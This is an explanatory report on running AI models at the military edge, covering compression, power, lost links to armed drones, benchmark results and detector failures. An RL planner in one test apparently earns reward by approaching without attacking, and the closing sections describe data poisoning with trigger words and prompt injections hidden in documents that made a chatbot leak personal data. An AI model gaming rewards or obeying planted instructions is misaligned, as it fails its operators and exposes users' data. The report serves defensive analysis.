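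Distance doesn't guarantee a data centre's safety either. In March 2026, Amazon announced that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* reports structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting. Amazon data centres in both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

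Amazon advised its customers to consider moving their work to other regions, and an armed force with copies of its software elsewhere could do the same. The strikes are therefore an argument for spreading computing over many sites, which edge AI does to an extreme degree. An enemy will destroy forward computers more often than data centres, but each hit disables one unit's tools instead of a whole region's.

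### Making a model fit

Jamming, delay and emissions push software onto drones and soldiers' laptops, where memory is limited. A model with *N* parameters, each stored in *b* bits, needs *N* × *b* / 8 bytes. A language model with 20 billion parameters therefore needs 40 GB in the common 16-bit format, 20 GB at 8 bits and 10 GB at 4 bits. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) presents a military model with about that many parameters, so the example is realistic.

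*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), a test of language models on military decisions, used a gaming laptop to represent a tactical device. The laptop's graphics processor has 16 GB of memory and draws about 150 W. The 20-billion-parameter model would fit only at 4 bits per parameter, leaving 6 GB for any other model on the processor and for its own working memory, which grows with the length of the text it handles.

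Storing parameters in fewer bits is called quantization. In its simplest form, software chooses a step size *s* and rounds each parameter *w* to the nearest multiple:

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

With a step size of 0.1, a parameter of 0.37 is rounded to 0.4, and the device stores only the whole number 4. Four bits can represent 16 different whole numbers, so each parameter is rounded to one of 16 levels. Developers usually give each small block of parameters its own step size to reduce rounding errors. Storing one 32-bit step size for every 64 parameters adds 1.25 GB to the 20-billion-parameter model, which brings the total from 10 GB to 11.25 GB.

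Li and colleagues used a 4-bit format whose levels are closer together near zero, where most parameters are, and also compressed the step sizes. Even so, their small models made markedly worse and less lawful decisions at 4 bits than at 16.

Pruning removes parameters that contribute little to the output. Setting scattered parameters to zero saves memory only if the software stores the zeros efficiently, and it saves time only if the processor can skip them. Removing whole layers or groups of parameters helps on any processor but tends to reduce accuracy more, so developers usually retrain the model for a while afterwards.

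In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". The teacher might rate a picture as 70% likely to be a tank, 25% an armoured personnel carrier and 5% a tractor. Those percentages carry more information than the label "tank" alone, because they show which vehicles look alike. The student may also learn the teacher's mistakes.

Often the best way to save memory is to give the model a narrower task. A detector that only has to find a dozen types of vehicle can't answer questions about bridges, but it might have just 10 million parameters and take up 10 MB at 8 bits, a thousandth of the space of the 4-bit language model.

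### Power and weight

Battery weight, as well as memory, is a problem for a squad on foot. Running a 150 W processor constantly for a three-day patrol would take 10.8 kWh. Lithium-ion batteries hold very roughly 200 Wh per kilogram, so the squad would have to carry 54 kg of them. If the squad asked ten questions an hour and each took 30 seconds, the processor would run for five minutes in every hour and the batteries would weigh about 4.5 kg. Far smaller models took about 30 seconds on Li and colleagues' laptop at 16 bits. The 4.5 kg excludes batteries for the screen and for the power the laptop draws while idle. A company with a vehicle can charge the laptop from the engine, so a vehicle is the more natural place for a language model.

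A small drone has less power to spare. Suppose its battery holds 100 Wh and its motors draw 200 W, which gives 30 minutes in the air. Running a detector on a 10 W processor would shorten the flight by about a minute and a half. A 150 W processor would cut the flight to 17 minutes, before counting the extra weight.

### Four layers

Because equipment and communication links differ so much, designers spread the work across layers. Cartwright, a retired Marine general, and Kandasamy, who runs the edge-AI company Latent AI, propose four layers. Kandasamy's company stands to gain from such a design, and their memo doesn't test it, but the memo clearly explains where each task could go.

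| Layer | Where it runs | What the models do | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical edge | Drones, underwater vehicles, soldiers' devices | Recognise familiar signals, pass on unfamiliar ones | Weak and often broken |
| Operational edge | Small computers with better access to power | Combine data from several sensors | Tactical communications |
| Command edge | Fixed or mobile sites | Analyse varied data for people who decide | Tactical communications |
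| Strategic edge | Central data centres, national command sites | Analyse live and past data, train and distribute models | Cable |

A drone's detector at the tactical edge might recognise a common type of launcher and report it at once. The operational layer, perhaps a computer in a vehicle, would compare the report with a radio bearing from another sensor. Staff at the command edge would see the combined result and decide what to do, while their software added context to the data and forwarded it for retraining. The strategic layer would train an improved detector and send it back down. Cartwright and Kandasamy want each problem solved as close to the edge as possible. They also put the shortest path from sensor to weapon in the tactical layer, and allow for either a person or a machine to control fire there.

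The plan depends on the drone detecting when an object is unfamiliar. Detectors often give a wrong label with high confidence, in which case a new vehicle is reported up the chain as a known type and nobody examines it. The memo also describes the strategic layer as the only one without constrained communications, although it acknowledges that every layer may come under electronic attack. That description looks optimistic after the strikes in the Gulf. If the strategic layer were lost, the detectors already on drones would keep working but would no longer improve.

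*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) proposes a similar flow for command posts. Software would condense large amounts of field data on its way up and send only short, relevant guidance back to the units. Matei and Reed worry that a richer view of the battlefield will tempt senior commanders to interfere in every tactical decision. A narrow link would make that harder, since 200-byte reports don't give a general enough detail to micromanage a platoon.

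### Stale models, lost devices and diverging copies

A local model contains no information about events since its last update. Over a 1 Mbit/s link, a new 10 GB language model would take 22 hours to arrive, while a 10 MB detector would take 80 seconds. Developers can also leave the large model in place and send a small set of additional parameters that adjusts it, which would take about seven minutes for a 50 MB set. A courier with a memory card may well be faster for anything bigger.

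Testing takes time too. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. It also calls for fresh tests after later changes, to make sure that no critical safety feature has degraded. An autonomous weapon whose algorithms change substantially may need new approval from senior officials. These rules are sensible, but rapid updates and thorough testing can conflict when an enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks. A unit then has to choose between an old model with known faults and a new one that nobody has finished testing.

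Forward units also lose equipment, as Turner's figures for radios and Starlink terminals show. An enemy who recovers a working drone may be able to copy its detector, then test camouflage against it in a workshop until the detector fails. A captured laptop could be worse, since it may hold orders and intelligence reports as well as a model. Encryption helps, but a device that must start without a person or a network has to store its own key. Units can limit the damage by loading only what a mission needs, but then they have less to consult when the link is down.

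The Pentagon requires stronger anti-tamper mechanisms where interference would have worse consequences. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the new directive had dropped a reference to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The reference is gone from one clause, but others still require developers to guard against interference by unauthorized parties.

Copies of a model can also diverge. One battalion may fine-tune its detector on vehicles in forest while its neighbour keeps the original, so the two label the same vehicle differently and headquarters counts it twice. Radio silence makes this worse, because a silent unit can receive a broadcast update while giving away very little, but can't confirm that the update arrived. Including the model's version number in every report would take only a few bytes and would at least show headquarters which copies differ.

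### Small models and the hybrid reply

Small language models know less than large ones, and compression doesn't fix that. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models scale so poorly to small devices that they may be unworkable on field exercises and operations. That claim is too strong, because the memory sum shows that a model of useful size can fit on a laptop. Testing would have to establish whether its answers are good enough. The paper accepts that narrower language services, such as summarising text or picking out key phrases, might run without a connection.

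Some of the knowledge a local model lacks can be kept in ordinary storage. The text of a 500-page manual takes about 1.5 MB, so a thousand manuals fit in 1.5 GB. The model can search them with the same retrieval method as the Pentagon's policy search tool, and *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* applies this method to disconnected networks. Retrieval supplies facts but does little to help a model that reasons badly about them.

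The usual reply to the objection is a hybrid, in which the local model handles routine work and sends harder problems to a large remote model when it has a link. Suppose the link works 70% of the time, the remote model gets 90% of questions right and the local one gets 60%. Sending questions to the remote model whenever possible gives 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81% right. But the hardest questions may come during heavy fighting, when jamming is also at its worst. If the local model gets only 40% of those right, the overall score drops to 75%, which still looks respectable even though the unit gets its worst answers when it most needs good ones. Forces that buy a hybrid should therefore test the local model on its own.

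### Losing the supervisor

A jammer that cuts a drone off from the data centre also cuts it off from the person watching it. If the drone is armed, nobody may be able to stop it. Losing the connection matters less for a laptop that drafts plans, because the officer who reads the draft is sitting in front of it, even if a lawyer or senior analyst at headquarters is out of reach.

US targeting doctrine is moving towards having a person monitor actions that AI initiates. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that Bloomberg reviewed an unpublished revision from April 2026 that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. To monitor a remote weapon, a person needs a working link throughout the attack, while a person who only approves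 the attack needs a link at the moment of decision, unless they decide beforehand.

Designers therefore have to decide in advance what an armed drone does when it loses contact with its pilot. If it flies home, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, and the onboard AI has gained the attacker little. If it continues towards the target the pilot chose, a person has still made the main decision, but nobody can call off the attack if a school bus pulls up beside it. If it looks for a new target, the software chooses what to attack.

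In 2012 the Department of Defense required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications were lost or degraded, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator hadn't already selected. The department's 2023 directive omits this rule but still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator selected. A drone that picks its own targets after losing contact would therefore count as autonomous and would normally need senior approval. The practical change may be small, but designers now have to infer the rule from the definition.

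*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, although officials often say it does. The directive exempts some operator-supervised defensive weapons from senior review, including some located away from the base they protect and connected to it by a network. Supervision of those remote weapons is only as reliable as the network. The directive's wording may soon change again, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report.

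When a weapon loses its link to the operator, much of the remaining control has to come from limits that a person set before launch. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon must finish its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator for more input. Human Rights Watch, which criticised much of the revision, welcomed the addition of a geographic limit.

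Time limits have a large effect on how much ground a commander's approval covers. A drone flying at 30 m/s that is allowed to search for two minutes after losing contact can reach anything within 3.6 km, an area of about 41 km². With a 20-second limit, it can reach anything within 600 m, or about 1.1 km². Cutting the time to a sixth reduces the area to a thirty-sixth, which makes it far more plausible that the commander knows what is there. A time limit also requires only a clock, while a geographic limit requires the drone to determine its position, and an enemy may be jamming satellite navigation.

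The record of the attack can also be lost. Half an hour of video at 4 Mbit/s takes 900 MB, which fits on a cheap memory card, and operators can retrieve a reconnaissance drone's log when it lands. An attack drone, however, usually destroys its log along with itself. If jamming cut the link for the last stretch, headquarters has no video of the seconds in which the software was steering alone. The Pentagon wants weapons to use technology that relevant personnel can audit, but that is of little help once the log is destroyed. Investigators would have to rely on footage from a second drone, if one was close enough to film the strike, and developers would lose the images they need to correct the detector.

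## Laboratory tests of models small enough for the field

In October 2025 researchers at EdgeRunner AI, a US company, claimed that a language model small enough to run on a laptop had reached "military task parity" with GPT-5, then one of the strongest cloud models.

### EdgeRunner 20B against GPT-5

*EdgeRunner 20B* describes the fine-tuning of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and adapt, on 1.6 million question-and-answer records made from military documents and websites. One language model summarised each document, another wrote questions and answers from its passages, and a third kept, corrected or discarded each pair.

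They then asked both models questions on four subjects. They ran each model at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A judge model built on Meta's Llama 3.3 compared each reply with a reference answer and marked it correct, partially correct or incorrect.

The table shows errors relative to those of GPT-5 at medium effort, so +32 means 32% more errors. The figures after ± are standard errors. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. The researchers called any gap with a p-value above 0.05 a tie.

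| Test set | Effort | GPT-5 | EdgeRunner 20B | p | Result for EdgeRunner 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (180 questions) | Low | +1 ± 16 | −4 ± 17 | 0.752 | Tie |
| | Medium | 0 ± 16 | −27 ± 14 | 0.102 | Tie |
| | High | +10 ± 17 | −28 ± 14 | 0.023 | Win |
| Combat medic (446) | Low | +33 ± 24 | +22 ± 20 | 0.574 | Tie |
| | Medium | 0 ± 20 | +32 ± 22 | 0.082 | Tie |
| | High | −10 ± 19 | +52 ± 26 | 0.002 | Loss |
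| Cyber operations (142) | Low | +65 ± 62 | +104 ± 75 | 0.512 | Tie |
| | Medium | 0 ± 41 | +39 ± 56 | 0.420 | Tie |
| | High | +57 ± 58 | +43 ± 58 | 0.805 | Tie |
| General military (5,000) | Low | +4.1 ± 1.8 | +9.8 ± 1.9 | 0.002 | Loss |
| | Medium | 0 ± 1.7 | −5.4 ± 1.8 | 0.003 | Win |
| | High | −1.3 ± 1.7 | −6.3 ± 1.8 | 0.005 | Win |

That makes three wins, seven ties and two losses. Fine-tuning also did little damage to the model's general abilities. On six public tests at three effort levels, the model scored significantly below gpt-oss-20b only in school mathematics at low effort.

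### What the ties leave open

A tie in a small sample doesn't show that two models are equal. On cyber operations at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5, but this counted as a tie because 142 questions are too few to tell whether the difference is real. The p-value implies a rough 95% range from 56% fewer errors to 135% more. To demonstrate parity, the researchers would have had to choose an acceptable gap in advance, say 10%, and show that the whole range fell inside it. The results on the 5,000 general questions would pass that test at every effort level, and they are the best evidence for the claim of parity.

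Running twelve comparisons also raises the chance that at least one difference will appear significant through luck alone. A common, rather strict correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.004. Both losses remain significant at that threshold, but only one of the wins does.

The most worrying result was in combat medicine, where EdgeRunner 20B made about 69% more errors than GPT-5 at high effort. EdgeRunner's errors also rose with each increase in effort, while GPT-5's fell. These changes are small enough to be noise, but a medic has no reason to expect a better answer from EdgeRunner's highest effort setting.

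The company withheld the actual error rates. Its standard errors allow a rough estimate, however, assuming that the researchers calculated them in the usual way. If a model gets a share *e* of *n* questions wrong, and *r* is the standard error as a fraction of *e*, then:

$$e = \frac{1}{1 + n r^2}$$

For GPT-5 at medium effort, this gives about 4% on cyber operations (six questions), 5% or 6% on combat medicine and 40% on the general set. These are upper limits because partial marks reduce the spread of scores. If every mistake on the general set earned half a mark, for example, the true figure would be nearer 20%. The cyber test is therefore almost too easy to separate the models. On the general set, both models often disagreed with the reference answers.

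Some of those disagreements may reflect the reference answers rather than the models. About 98% of the test questions came from a version of the pipeline that had produced the training data. The researchers used different prompts for the tests and removed questions that closely matched training records, and three US Army officers checked the results. These steps make direct copying an unlikely explanation for the scores, but a model trained on the pipeline's output may learn what its answers tend to emphasise. For example, one sample question asks how "systemic disruption" helps to defeat an enemy in a city, and the reference answer lists three mechanisms. GPT-5 could name three other sensible ones and lose marks. EdgeRunner 20B never won on the cyber questions, which a former Army cyber expert wrote from scratch.

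Judge models also make mistakes. Li and colleagues compared them with human experts on 27 military scenarios and found that the judges agreed with the experts on legality 89% of the time with a detailed checklist and 71% without one. A reference answer gives a judge some guidance, but less than a checklist does.

EdgeRunner AI has a commercial interest in the result, and it withholds the test sets on national security grounds. It offers audits to US military personnel and civil servants, so the Pentagon could check the result, but outside researchers can't.

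The published comparison also covers only two models from 2025, one of them GPT-5. Li and colleagues tested its successor, GPT-5.4 Pro, in early 2026, and OpenAI says it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra that September. A company could fine-tune a newer small model too, so the gap today could be wider or narrower.

### Speed and running costs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers measured the speed of gpt-oss-20b, which has the same structure as their own model, on three machines. It generated 262 tokens a second on an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card, 95 on a MacBook Pro and 23 on a MacBook Air. GPT-5 generated 155 through OpenAI's online service.

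The paper assumes that a typical exchange has 10,890 tokens of input, including earlier conversation and passages from manuals, and 2,625 tokens of output. At the measured speeds, such an exchange would take about 11 seconds on the graphics card, 34 seconds on the MacBook Pro and nearly two and a half minutes on the MacBook Air. The longest wait may be tolerable for a question about vehicle maintenance but not for one about treating a bleeding casualty.

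Whether running the model locally saves money depends on how heavily soldiers use it. At 2025 prices, the researchers estimate that 25 questions per working day would cost $249 a year per user in the cloud. Longer tasks, in which the model searches and calls other programs, would cost $6,273. Monitoring a data feed once a minute, day and night, would cost $14,454. They count local use as free once the user has a machine, which leaves out electricity, repairs and batteries. A $5,000 computer would take 20 years to pay for itself on ordinary questions but about four months on constant monitoring. The MacBook Air couldn't check a feed every minute, because each check would take it about a minute and a half.

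### What compression costs in accuracy

EdgeRunner 20B's scores already include the effect of quantization, since most of its parameters are stored in a 4-bit format. The loss in performance from quantization varies widely among other models.

Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, compressed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. The smallest 3-bit version was 77% smaller than the 16-bit original, and its average score on five public tests fell from 69.5 to 65.5. A slightly larger 3-bit version, 73% smaller than the original, scored 68.8. The smallest version lost nine points on school mathematics but less than one on a multiple-choice test of common sense. A compressed model might therefore summarise reports nearly as well as the original but be worse at calculating how much fuel a convoy needs.

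Storing a model at more bits doesn't always make its answers more accurate. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found almost no loss from 8-bit storage, but *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports an exception. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered 95.3% of questions correctly at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, but only 65.1% at 8 bits. The method of compression must therefore matter too. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this with 76 combinations of model, method and bit-width. At the same number of bits, the loss ranged from slight to severe, depending on the method, the size of the model and the task. A force that buys a compressed model should therefore ask for test results from the exact version it will install.

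Li and colleagues found that lower numerical precision hurt performance much more when they asked models with three to four billion parameters to make decisions in 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini scored 0.22 out of 1 for decision quality at 16 bits and 0.12 at 4 bits. The share of its recommendations that complied with the law of war fell from 35% at 16 bits to 23.5% at 8 bits and 12% at 4 bits. Claude Opus 4.6, a large cloud model, scored 0.84 for decision quality, and 92% of its recommendations complied.

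Most of the gap between Phi-3 Mini and Claude therefore existed before Phi-3 Mini was compressed. These results don't contradict EdgeRunner AI's, because its model is at least five times larger and has military training, but the task here was of a harder kind. Running EdgeRunner 20B on the same scenarios would show whether its knowledge of doctrine carries over to decisions.

### Detectors on drone-sized computers

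Detectors are much easier to fit on small hardware. In *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring*, Ye and Kyrkou (2026) ran three sizes of YOLO11, a widely used family of detectors, on an Nvidia Jetson Orin NX, a computer module small enough for a drone. They scored accuracy out of 100, with missed objects and false alarms lowering the score. A detector's box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the total area covered by the two boxes.

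| Detector | Accuracy | Images per second at 10 W | Images per second at 40 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (YOLO11n) | 37.6 | 43.7 | 93.5 |
| Medium (YOLO11s) | 41.6 | 24.5 | 62.9 |
| Large (YOLO11m) | 46.3 | 11.5 | 29.5 |

The wattages are limits that Ye and Kyrkou set on the module, not measured consumption. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports a measured peak close to the lower limit, 11.4 W, for a detector processing 24 drone images a second on a smaller Jetson module. In *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), converting a fruit detector to a format tuned for the chip cut the time per image from about 29 milliseconds to 6, with little change in accuracy.

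For a drone with a 100 Wh battery and motors that draw 200 W, switching from the small detector at 10 W to the large one at 40 W would shorten its flight by about three and a half minutes and raise accuracy by nearly nine points. That could be worthwhile for a drone watching one wood but not for one on a long patrol.

The accuracy scores depend heavily on the test images. The small detector scored 37.6 on varied drone footage from Chinese cities, which includes pedestrians and bicycles, but 94.0 on overhead views of cars, buses and lorries on roads in Cyprus. Both sets show civilian traffic, so neither score measures how well the detector would find a launcher under a camouflage net.

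### A planner trained on one graphics card

Software that generates plans is harder to judge, and Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, note that public tests of complete systems remain scarce. Corbett (2026), of the US Army Cyber Institute, reports a squad-level test in *AGAMOTTO*, a project within the Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme. Unlike most edge AI, AGAMOTTO trains in the field as well as running there, because every mission has different ground and a different enemy. Corbett allowed six hours for training on a single RTX 5090 in a computer that costs $4,000 to $5,000.

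AGAMOTTO uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulation and learns to prefer those that earn more points. The state is what the software knows at each moment, here the coordinates of its squad and of the objective. An action is a small movement or a shot. The reward is the number of points that follows, and for an order to attack and destroy an enemy squad Corbett set these values:

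| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed (ends the attempt) | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed (ends the attempt) | −5 |
| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Moving closer to the enemy, per decision | +0.002 |
| Moving away, per decision | −0.0008 |
| Hitting an obstacle | −0.002 |
| Reaching 5,000 steps (ends the attempt) | 0 |

The software tries to maximise the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

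$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward *k* steps ahead. Corbett set γ to 0.99, so a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 now.

Corbett ran five versions of the training, with the simulation running at 50 times normal speed. All finished within four hours, but none produced a successful attack. The three with the highest rewards, averaging 7.75 to 8.66 points, killed no enemies and lost no soldiers. Another lost one soldier per attempt and killed no enemies. The last, which got no points for individual deaths, killed an average of one enemy and lost half a soldier per attempt.

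Corbett thinks the software settled too early on a route that was better only than similar ones. The reward table suggests why that route was attractive. A squad can earn up to 10 points by edging closer for 5,000 steps without firing. If it instead fights ten enemies at even odds, and the winning side loses nobody, it gains 9.5 points for a victory or loses 10 for a defeat, so its expected score is slightly below zero. A squad can therefore score well by approaching without ever attacking, even though it fails its mission.

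The simulation was also simple. Each side had about ten soldiers with small arms and no vehicles, artillery or aircraft. Soldiers moved in fixed formations and couldn't take cover inside buildings or send scouts ahead. The software received the enemy's position, which a real squad leader often has to guess.

AGAMOTTO did manage the simpler task of copying a leader's planned route from the Army's existing map software and playing it through in the simulation, which can help to estimate marching times and the ranges at which shooting might start. Corbett concludes that reinforcement learning alone probably cannot generate plans in the time available, and proposes starting from the leader's own plan and improving it. He has not yet tested that idea, or tried the system with squad leaders.

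### From correct answers to useful ones

A question-and-answer test mainly measures whether a model can reproduce what the manuals contain. This is useful, since a model that gets doctrine wrong isn't worth carrying. But the questions can be very different from the problems soldiers face. EdgeRunner AI's sample question for medics is how to prevent disease under the Army's field sanitation manual, and the reference answer is to assess the environment, take sanitation measures and coordinate with the sanitation team. A medic whose platoon has diarrhoea needs more specific instructions, such as how much chlorine to put in the water.

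Average scores also don't show which answers are wrong. If a model errs on 5% of questions and its errors are independent, a medic who asks 20 questions has about a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. That error might be a wrong form number, which wastes a few minutes, or a wrong dose, which can kill. A test that scores both errors the same can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

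GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer 18% of Li and colleagues' scenarios, while the small models refused fewer than 2%. An officer may find a refusal useless, but most of the small models' recommendations broke the law of war, so their readiness to answer did not indicate quality. EdgeRunner AI's researchers say they are preparing tests of refusals.

Even a perfect score would not measure how much the model adds to what soldiers already have. The same laptop could hold the manuals with an ordinary search function, which uses far less power and shows the original text. A fair trial would compare medics using the model with medics using the searchable manuals, counting correct treatments and the minutes each took.

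## Tests of how models fail: unfamiliar scenes, deliberate attack and simulated crises

Conditions in the field often differ from those in laboratory tests, because seasons change, units move to new regions and the enemy tries to cause mistakes. Some researchers therefore look for the conditions that make a model fail.

### A detector in the wrong landscape

During training, a detector learns whatever features separate the labelled objects from their surroundings, which may not be the features a soldier would name. If most training images come from a desert, the detector may recognise a launcher by its dark outline on pale sand or the tracks behind it. In winter, snow blurs the outline and covers the tracks. Smoke hides edges, and a camouflage net breaks up the shape. These changes are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers trained a model on and the data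 it receives in use.

Some shifts cause false alarms rather than misses. A forested region might be full of long timber lorries that never appeared in the training images, and the detector may label them as launchers even in clear weather. A tester who counts only how many real launchers the detector finds would not notice these false alarms.

Testers can also hide the problem by accident. Drone video frames taken a second apart are nearly identical, so a tester who shuffles all the frames and sets aside a fifth for testing will test the detector on near copies of its training images. Setting aside all the footage from one region or one winter usually gives a lower, more realistic score.

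Project Maven, the Pentagon effort behind Maven Smart System, sent its first detector to the Middle East in December 2017 to analyse video from reconnaissance drones. A week into the trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building about 80% of the time, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Russia's invasion of Ukraine later gave the Pentagon its first chance to try Maven in a conventional war between two armies. The Kyiv Independent relayed Bloomberg's assessment that the technology was improving but still needed a lot of work. In a comparison published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

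The 80% and 60% figures come from different images and probably from different tasks, and neither includes a false-alarm rate, so they don't show that the move to Ukraine caused the drop. They are also too old to describe the software that headquarters use now. Ye and Kyrkou's tests on civilian traffic are newer evidence that a detector's score depends heavily on the images.

### Why most alarms can be false

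Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 1% are launchers. It catches 90% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 5% of everything else. It will flag 90 of the 100 launchers, along with 495 of the 9,900 other objects. Only 90 of its 585 alarms are real, or about 15%:

$$P(\text{launcher} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15$$

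The table changes the assumptions, still with 10,000 objects.

| Case | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Detector catches every launcher | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Only 0.1% of objects are launchers | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| Snow cuts detection to 60% and doubles false alarms | 60 | 990 | 6% |

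Cutting false alarms to a fifth of their number triples the quality of the alarms, while catching the last ten launchers barely improves it. This is because launchers are rare, so most of the objects the detector could misidentify are not launchers.

The same arithmetic affects the confidence score beside each box on the screen. Suppose half the objects in the training data were launchers, and the scores were accurate for that data. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so the image multiplied the original even odds by nine. Where 1% of objects are launchers, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by nine gives 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. About eleven in twelve objects that score 90% there may therefore be something else, such as farm lorries.

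A second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If a radar with the same error rates checks all 585 alarms, about 81 launchers and 25 other objects remain, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining alarms are real. However, the two sensors together miss 19 launchers instead of ten. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a large metal vehicle may trigger false alarms in both sensors.

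To find out whether a detector has weakened, a unit has to check a random sample of objects, including those that raised no alarm, because the alarm log doesn't record missed launchers. Estimating a detection rate of about 90% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 35 real launchers. If launchers make up 1% of the objects, the unit has to label about 3,500 objects to find that many, which few units at the front have time to do.

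### Deliberate attack

Decoys are an old way to cause errors on purpose. An inflatable launcher can fool both people and detectors, and it costs far less than a missile. If an enemy adds 300 decoys to the starting case and the detector flags 90% of them, the share of real launchers among its alarms falls from 15% to under 11%. Thermal cameras and radar can expose a cheap decoy, so enemies have a reason to add heaters and metal.

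Other attacks target the model itself. Researchers with a copy of a detector can calculate which changes to a picture make the detector more likely to give a wrong answer. They can then print those changes as a pattern and attach it to an object, where a person might see only odd stickers. The pattern has to work at different distances, angles and light levels, so these attacks are harder outdoors than on a computer, where the attacker controls every pixel.

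In a much-cited 2018 experiment, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The image classifier they were attacking misread the sign in all of the laboratory pictures and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The researchers had full access to the classifier, which only had to name the sign and didn't have to find it in a wide scene. An attacker without that access to a drone's detector faces a harder task.

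DARPA likewise says that most tests of these attacks take place under "relatively pristine control", and it considers the risks to AI systems on the battlefield largely unknown. Its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a red team, a group permitted to attack its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme with four experiments on autonomous ground and air vehicles. Bastian, the programme's manager, wants to learn how an enemy could combine several attacks to cause real harm, which tests of single attacks can't reveal.

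The ground vehicle has cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and the drone has ordinary and thermal cameras. When a prospective bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, DARPA answered in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team would have to consider several. DARPA also plans to give attackers different amounts of information about the target, so the exercises should help show how much an enemy gains by capturing a drone. Kitware, a US software company, leads the development of physical attacks. GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a $4.7 million award from February 2026, so the programme may take a while to produce its main results.

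Developers can defend a detector by adding attacked images to its training data, which helps most against attacks that resemble those images. Software can also compare successive frames, since a pattern that works from one angle may fail from another. If a second type of sensor is added, the attacker has to fool both. None of these methods guarantees protection, and the extra processing uses power, which is limited on a small drone.

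Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker puts false examples into the data that developers use for training. The poisoned model can behave normally in tests and fail only when a particular trigger appears. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic in which 250 documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish whenever a chosen word appeared. ExecutiveGov applies the finding to models "of any size", but the largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the biggest commercial ones. Gibberish is also easy to notice, so a trigger that made a model leave one type of vehicle out of its summaries would be more useful to an enemy. The experiment doesn't establish how many documents that would take.

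Developers can reduce the risk by recording where each piece of training data came from and testing the finished model on examples they collected separately. This is easier for a detector with 50,000 labelled images than for a commercial language model trained on much of the internet.

An attacker can also influence a model after training, through the text it processes. A language model receives its user's request and any documents it looks up as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the rest. An enemy could therefore hide an instruction in a web page or document that intelligence staff are likely to collect. ExecutiveGov mentions an experiment in which such an instruction made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, has used a cruder method, publishing propaganda to try to get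 chatbots to repeat it. Atlantic Council researchers found popular chatbots citing its sites. This gives some support to the service members who disliked GenAI.mil's use of cached search results.

Filters catch some hidden instructions, but restricting a model's permissions is a more dependable defence because it limits the damage even when an attack succeeds. A model that can only draft a summary may still mislead an analyst, but it can't send files or move a unit's fuel. However, these restrictions remove the automation that makes agents attractive.

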